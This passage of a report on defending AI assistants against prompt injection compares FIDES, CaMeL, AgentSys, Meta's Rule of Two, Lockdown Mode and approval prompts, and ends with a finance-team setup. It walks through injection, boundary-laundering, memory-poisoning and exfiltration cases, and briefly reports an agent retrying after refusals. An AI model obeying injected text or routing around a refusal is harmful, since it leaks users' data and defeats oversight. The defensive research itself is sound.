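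In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The agent can't plan this without learning something from the emails. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, then show the agent the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it.

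A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. This is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on the answer. But an attacker can still choose the answer and make the assistant create an unwanted event.

An agent's choice of actions can also leak data. The guarantee in FIDES covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what someone could infer from the sequence of its tool calls. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe a similar gap in CaMeL. If a secret number determines how many times a plan opens a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

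### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated accounts. The table shows the share of user tasks the agents completed without attacks, and how many injections succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
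| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks on both agents. The hidden variables in FIDES mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those policies. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed 84% without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead under the policies grew from 8 to 16 points.

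The zeros depend on some judgements by the researchers. AgentDojo's automatic check counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies and 20 against the ordinary agent with policies. Costa and colleagues reviewed these and excluded them, for example because the policy permitted the action or because the attack only changed some text. A user who received a false summary might count such a text change as a successful attack.

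The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The test therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not how well an organisation would label its own data. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because of a large payment, without opening the untrusted description. The amount was labelled as trusted, but an outsider who sends a payment also chooses its amount.

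### Counting the user's approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons make secure designs look worse than they are. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already ask the user to confirm consequential actions. A fair comparison should therefore count these interruptions, but earlier tests assumed that an undefended agent could act freely.

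With o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without an interruption, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. Their overall completion rates were similar, but across all completed tasks FIDES needed about 19 approvals and the ordinary agent about 48.

Kolluri and colleagues then improved FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and policies, so that it could account for them when planning. The new version, PRUDENTIA, must justify opening a hidden variable and list its likely next tool calls. It completed 59.1% of tasks without interruption.

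PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves work, but a mistaken endorsement is more serious because it covers every later action based on that email. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that such a review also depends on the user being able to see everything the agent will receive. If the email contains hidden text, the user could endorse a payload without seeing it.

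In a test of browser agents, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA resisted all of them and needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text. Many everyday tasks would be harder.

In the AgentDojo test, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject every malicious action. Real users may approve some, especially if they see many requests. Asking less often should help, but the approval screen also has to show where the data came from in a way that an attacker can't manipulate.

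### CaMeL on newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL ran without data policies, so only its fixed plans provided protection. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Newer models may still need CaMeL, since adaptive attacks still succeed much more often than fixed ones. The low rates don't show that CaMeL without policies would stop an attacker from changing the address in Bob's email, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to add an action that the user didn't request.

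On 112 workplace tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it sees any, so the researchers had to add the exact format of the results to every tool description.

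CaMeL also takes longer because it uses two models. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls. At one to two seconds per call, reading ten emails one at a time could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests, reading several items in one call, and using ordinary code for data in a fixed format. They say reusing plans and using ordinary code cut time and token use by up to half in their company's tests, but they haven't published the details.

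### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited how agents pass on requests. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The main agent got the applications from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary.

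An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The main agent treated the summary as untrusted, but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request because it came from the agent acting as its user, so it included the attacker's email in its plan. All three agents used CaMeL, but their protections didn't cover the request from the main agent to the messaging agent.

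Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. No attack succeeded in 949 cases on any of the five models. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion of the workplace tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

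### AgentSys: keep the text out, but let the plan change

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, lets the main agent change its plan as it learns more. For each tool call, the main agent starts a worker agent with its own context. The worker reads the raw result and can start further workers if it needs other tools. It returns only the fields the main agent asked for, and ordinary software checks their format.

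For example, if the main agent requests the total and due date of an invoice, the rest of the invoice never enters its context. A payload therefore can't stay in the context and influence every later step, as it can in an ordinary agent.

This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%. Adding a validator for tool calls and a step that removes suspicious text cut it to 0.78%. When not under attack, AgentSys completed 64.4% of user tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Its shorter context may explain why it lost no usefulness, since long contexts also make agents worse at ordinary tasks.

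On another benchmark, attacks on AgentSys succeeded in 4.25% of cases. Its main agent, unlike CaMeL's privileged model, reads the values the workers return and can change its plan in response. A free-text field could therefore carry an injected instruction to the main agent, though a date field leaves little room for one. This design lets AgentSys handle more kinds of task than CaMeL, but with less protection.

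### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that doesn't require labels or a special interpreter. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it as saying that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
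- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval, according to a summary on MEXC. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) notes that the rule was inspired by a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changing something. An agent that can delete files has this property even if it can't send any data out. A designer can apply the rule early, just by listing what the agent reads and what its tools can do.

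The rule is hard to apply to personalised assistants because most of them need all three properties. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The rule requires supervision for this assistant, so its safety depends on how carefully a person checks each request. CaMeL and FIDES can let such an assistant do more by itself because they check individual actions instead of restricting the whole session.

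Another objection is that two properties can be enough for serious harm. Meta's diagram labels every pair "Safe", but, as with the lethal trifecta, an agent that can't steal data might still delete a user's work or mislead them.

Considering each session separately also leaves a gap if a designer doesn't count saving a memory as changing something. An agent could then save a poisoned memory in one session and act on it in a later session, where it reads nothing untrusted, and each session would have only two of the properties. Counting memory writes as changes would close this gap, but many more assistants would then need supervision.

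### False content in a permitted action

All these designs have difficulty with false information that fits the user's request. If an invoice makes the quarantined model report a false total, the assistant can still follow its plan correctly and send a summary with that total to a manager who is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary.

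A stricter policy could also require the content of each message to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of any outside email without approval. For payments, the software could compare the account number with the company's supplier records, but there is no similar record for checking a general summary.

### Attacks from trusted sources

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request and the tools are honest. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as the user's request, so an assistant using CaMeL would have based its plan on that text. A data policy could still have stopped the theft if it covered image loading. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the user's request too, but this relies on a detector that an attacker may be able to evade.

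A malicious employee or a poisoned skill file poses a similar problem if the system labels internal email and installed skills as trusted. Labelling them untrusted would prevent this but block much ordinary work.

Saved memories can also contain a stranger's text, and the assistant may trust that text if it doesn't keep the source labels. This resembles boundary laundering, except that the text passes between sessions instead of between agents.

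### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

A fixed plan can include alternatives, such as replying to one person if an email contains an invoice and to another if it doesn't. An attacker can influence which alternative the assistant chooses but can't add a new one. A fixed plan doesn't help if the user asks the assistant to complete every task in a to-do list, because the list determines what the assistant should do.

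Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, or roughly 20 of the 97 tasks. Some need only a yes-or-no answer, which FIDES can handle. For others, the agent has to read the text and then needs approval for consequential actions. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES's policies blocked as intended.

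### Writing the policies

Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and label the data it returns. Some labels are easy to derive. For example, Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. But a recipient may have since shared the email more widely, and a company may have many documents with no reliable record of who should see them.

Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They recommend keeping common rules in one place and using stricter checks for actions that could do more harm. Reading a calendar might need only a check on the data's source, while moving a file might need a quick confirmation and making a payment might need approval by more than one method.

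Some policies apply to a whole sequence of actions. For example, a security team might let an assistant disconnect a computer from the network only after someone approves it. CaMeL checks for approval when it reaches the disconnection step, which may come after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. If the plan could reach that step without approval, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how, so that the model can write a better plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't check facts that the assistant learns only while the plan is running, so it still needs CaMeL's checks at each step.

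## What can an organisation do when it deploys an assistant?

An organisation that buys an assistant can decide what the assistant reads, what it may do and who uses it. The organisation chooses the connectors, sets the file permissions, and decides on memory, optional features and logging. The vendor has to fix faults in the model, in how the product displays answers, and in the sandbox that runs code. With EchoLeak, for example, customers could only wait for Microsoft to fix it.

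Claude Cowork is an example of this division. When it works on a user's own computer, Anthropic runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. Customers can't repair a flaw in that separation, but they can stop locally installed connectors and extensions from running on computers they manage.

The vendor decides which controls customers get. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, a ChatGPT administrator can block a whole shared drive in Google Drive but not a single folder. To keep ChatGPT from accessing a payroll folder in a shared drive, a company would have to move the folder or block the whole drive.

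### The customer's controls

| Control | What it limits | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up file permissions | Accidental exposure to colleagues; the amount an attacker can steal through one user | Files the user really needs |
| Narrow connector access, such as read-only | Unwanted changes and messages | Reading still lets payloads in |
| Separate assistants for outside mail and sensitive files | Theft of files by email | Users who copy text between them; shared memory |
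| Limits on outgoing connections | Exfiltration | Approved services that relay data; tools outside the limit |
| Sensitivity labels | Use of confidential items | Unlabelled items; faults in the control |
| Memory turned off or set to expire | Memory poisoning; details used in the wrong setting | Harm before the expiry date; rules in instruction files |
| Approval of risky actions | Unwanted payments, messages and deletions | Inattentive reviewers; false facts in a normal-looking request |
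| Logging | Attacks that go unnoticed | Doesn't prevent the first theft |
| Testing | Wrong settings and known attacks | New attacks |
| Incident response | How long an attack lasts | Can't recover data that has left |

An organisation can deploy two separate assistants, one that reads outside mail but has no access to sensitive files, and another that reads those files but no outside content. This can block data theft even when the model obeys an injection, but a user who needs both assistants to answer a question has to combine the results. A simpler version is to keep sensitive files out of the assistant's reach. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells users not to keep financial records, passwords or personal data in any folder Claude can access, but this depends on every user following the rule.

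Expiry dates for memories work only if copies keep the original date. Otherwise, a copy of a poisoned memory could remain after the original expires. An administrator could also search the stored memories for suspicious rules. *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* lists memories among the records that customers can retrieve through OpenAI's compliance interface.

### Administrator settings in ChatGPT and Claude

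ChatGPT has separate settings for who can use a connected app, which actions the app can take, and when ChatGPT asks for approval. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator could limit the Outlook app to the finance team, allow it to read mail but not send it, and require approval even for reading. App developers may add actions later, so another setting lets administrators enable only the new read actions, or none of the new actions.

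OpenAI generally leaves new apps off by default for Enterprise customers but turns apps on by default for Business customers. A small company on the Business plan could therefore have apps available that nobody there has reviewed.

The connected service has its own permissions. Before ChatGPT can use some Outlook or Teams actions, a Microsoft administrator has to approve access for the whole organisation. On Microsoft's confirmation screen, they can only accept or refuse the entire request. To apply least privilege, they first have to turn off unneeded actions in ChatGPT, which reduces the permissions requested. Google administrators may also have to authorise ChatGPT's access to Drive.

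Administrators can also exclude emails with chosen sensitivity labels, but this control doesn't check the labels on attached files. Some settings are easy to misread. In Google Drive, an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, while in Teams, clearing the lists removes the restriction. OpenAI advises testing one permitted item and one restricted item after each change.

Companies that use Copilot rely on file permissions and data loss prevention rules, both of which played a part in the leaks that involved no attacker. The data loss prevention rules let labelled emails through in early 2026, so the same kind of test would be worthwhile for Copilot too.

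Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes similar controls. Cowork is on by default for most organisations on these plans. In each task, members have to approve connector tools that can change data, unless an owner lets them choose "Allow for all tasks". Tools that a connector marks as read-only are exempt. Most custom connectors don't mark their read-only tools, so users get approval requests even for harmless lookups.

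Cowork's network limits have a larger gap. A company can restrict which domains Cowork's code can contact, but the restriction doesn't cover web search, the web-fetch tool or connectors, including the one that operates the user's Chrome browser. An administrator who approves two domains might think Cowork can reach nothing else. They need to use separate settings to close the other routes.

### Lockdown Mode

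OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for Enterprise and some other managed plans, and an update in June extended it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI recommends it for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

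The setting applies the trifecta argument by removing ways for data to leave, rather than by trying to recognise injections. Ordinary software enforces the limits. The table follows the feature list in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Attack this hinders | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Sending data through web requests | Results may be old or missing |
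| Images in answers | May not appear; none come from the web | Hiding data in an image address | No pictures from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off | Thefts like ShadowLeak | No long research or tasks on websites |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | Code that sends data out | No programs that need live data |
| File downloads | Off | Requests to an attacker's server | The user has to upload files by hand |

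Stored pages should also stop attacks like the alphabetical directory, because the site's server receives no requests when ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds.

Apps are the main complication with Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't turn apps off automatically, because some essential work depends on them. An administrator could therefore turn on Lockdown Mode and still leave an app through which data can leak.

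OpenAI advises these administrators against enabling any app they don't trust, or any write action whose results an attacker might see. For example, a comment in a project tracker that outside contractors can read could leak data. A background service could leak the contents of even a file in a private folder, as in ReLeak. Read actions in trusted apps are less likely to leak data, though they give an attacker more to steal.

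Lockdown Mode doesn't affect memory, uploaded files, shared conversations or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An injection in an uploaded invoice can still make ChatGPT report the wrong total. In principle, it could also plant a false memory that causes harm later in a chat without Lockdown Mode. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

OpenAI doesn't claim that the setting makes theft impossible. Researchers at Check Point found a way round it, which OpenAI had patched by November 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

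### What an approval prompt shows

Asking a person to approve risky actions works only if they can tell that something is wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask the person to allow an action but give no context.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even the exact details of an action aren't enough for a reviewer to judge it. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse unless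 they know how the agent made the file.

The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
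| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising that information better is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that better organisation lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, so reviewers who rarely see an attack might do worse.

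### Whether people keep reading the prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

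Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Deciding whether a payment is genuine is also a different task from reading code.

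This decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue, but tiredness may not be the only cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may also approve requests out of habit or to meet a deadline. Many stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do, with some reports involving both.

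People also miss attacks when nothing prompts them to look. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 participants to do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. In some tasks, experts did worse than other participants. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to check.

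### Fewer prompts and automatic checks

An organisation can reduce approval fatigue by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask for permission only when it needs something outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If the sandbox is set up incorrectly, the agent can do harm without asking anyone.

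A classifier can also take over part of the reviewer's job. Claude's auto mode checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In the experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the commands were not prompt injections. It also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs with 720 injection attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had little to prevent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attacks weren't optimised against either reviewer, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

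Hossain and colleagues tested a check that records which files the agent used to make each new file and compares the result of an action with the user's restrictions, without using a language model. In the auditor example, its record would show that report.csv came from full invoice rows. With one agent, the check reduced the number of runs in which an attack caused harm from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. When the record of the agent's actions was incomplete, the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, because the check blocked actions it couldn't assess.

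These results favour keeping human approval for a small number of serious actions, such as making payments, messaging outsiders and changing permissions. The approval prompt should show the user's original request, the exact action and where its details came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action can be undone. A refusal should be final, since one person interviewed for the study said an agent had tried another method after several refusals.

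### Testing and incident response

An organisation should test its own configuration, because a vendor's benchmark can't detect that someone gave the wrong team access to a connector. Testers can put harmless payloads in every source the assistant reads, including payloads designed to trigger on a later request or save a memory. They should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the organisation adds a connector. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could be about 3%.

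After a suspected attack, the organisation should disconnect the affected connectors, stop the assistant's running tasks and preserve the logs. Changing a setting may not stop the attack. In Cowork, for example, new network limits apply only to new sessions, so an attack in an open session could continue under the old limits. The organisation then has to find everyone who received the suspect email or file, remove it, and check any memories and documents the assistant has created since.

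Good logs make incidents much easier to investigate. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork can record whether each action was approved by the user, rejected or automatic. An identifier links the events that followed from one request, so an investigator can trace an odd web request back to the task that led to it. The organisation should keep logs for at least as long as the assistant keeps memories. Otherwise, by the time a poisoned memory takes effect, the record of how it got there may be gone.

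### Official guidance

Security agencies advise organisations to plan for some prompt injections to succeed. In his post for the UK's NCSC, David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's suggested steps follow ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI.

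In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to keep monitoring their agents. It also recommends considering alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should build in security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks.

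The NIST and OWASP documents are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. NIST's classification can help an organisation write down which attackers it expects and what they can access. Comparing a plan with OWASP's list could show, for instance, that the plan covers malicious emails but not memory poisoning.

NIST, OWASP and the security agencies treat prompt injection as a continuing risk. The agencies advise organisations to limit the assistant's access and begin with low-risk work, which fits the evidence from adaptive attacks. The advice is less useful to a company choosing between two products, because it doesn't specify an acceptable attack success rate.

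### Contract terms

A contract can cover some of what the customer can't control. It should state whether the vendor may train on prompts, files, stored memories and users' ratings of answers. Ratings are easy to forget, but attackers can also use them to poison a model. The customer needs this clause even when security settings are on. For example, turning on Lockdown Mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

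The contract should treat data that leaves because of an injection as a reportable incident. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access, since the assistant used the victim's own permissions. The contract should also set a deadline in hours, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for another to report a breach "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number. Many fixes happen on the vendor's servers, where customers can't see them, so a customer may also want to be told about serious flaws that the vendor has already patched.

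Whether a contract protects an organisation's data can depend on product settings. Anthropic's agreement on US health data covers Cowork on a user's computer only after the customer applies a particular configuration, which also disables the cloud version. Connected apps may come from other companies with their own terms. OpenAI doesn't verify the custom apps customers add to ChatGPT, and warns that these apps may let users share protected health information with third parties.

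### An assistant for a finance team

Suppose a finance team wants an assistant that reads invoices from suppliers and drafts the payments. It needs untrusted email and private financial records, and its drafts can lead to real payments. A cautious configuration could look like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Email | Read-only access to one mailbox for invoices, with a new session for each invoice |
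| Files | Read-only access to purchase orders and the list of approved suppliers |
| Payments | Can create a draft but not release it |
| Web, images and outgoing messages | Off |
| Memory | Off; the finance manager keeps the rules in a file the assistant can't edit |
| Logs | Each draft links to the original email |

The payment tool should accept a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, but no bank account. Ordinary software then fills in the account from the list of approved suppliers. A company could build part of this with OpenAI's workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data require approval by default, and the agent's builder can limit the values an action accepts.

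Suppose an attacker hides text in an invoice, claiming that the supplier has a new bank account and telling the assistant to send a list of all suppliers to an outside address. Even if the model follows these instructions, it has no tool for sending the list and no field for the new account, so the money would go to the real supplier's existing account.

The attacker could try to change the amount instead. If $P$ is the unpaid part of the purchase order and $t$ is a permitted margin, the software can reject any draft whose amount $A$ doesn't satisfy

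$$A \le (1+t)P$$

With $P$ = £4,800 and $t$ = 2%, the assistant could draft at most £4,896. For bills without a purchase order, such as electricity, a person would need to check the amount against the original invoice.

Payment references are a less obvious way for private data to leak. A supplier can read the reference on its bank statement, so a dishonest supplier could use an injection to make the assistant write private data there. The software should allow only the invoice number in the reference, and check that this number appears in the email.

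A member of the finance team then reviews the draft next to the original invoice and the purchase order. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the best prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest one, which would add just under two hours of work a month for 400 invoices. If the software stopped 90% of false drafts and the reviewer approved 24.2% of the rest, about 2.4% of all false drafts would get through, compared with 5.5% at the simplest prompt's approval rate of 55.0%. The real figures could be worse, because a draft that passes the software's checks is also more likely to look normal to a person.

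An attacker could still make the assistant overlook an invoice, so the software should compare the number of invoices received with the number of drafts. The attacker could also persuade an employee to change a supplier's account on the approved list. That fraud doesn't need an assistant, and the usual precaution is to call the supplier on a number the company already has.

The joint guidance raises the question of whether the team needs a language model for all of this. Some suppliers can send invoices in a structured electronic format, with the amount and invoice number in fixed fields. Ordinary software can process those, so the assistant would handle only invoices that arrive as free text or scanned pages.
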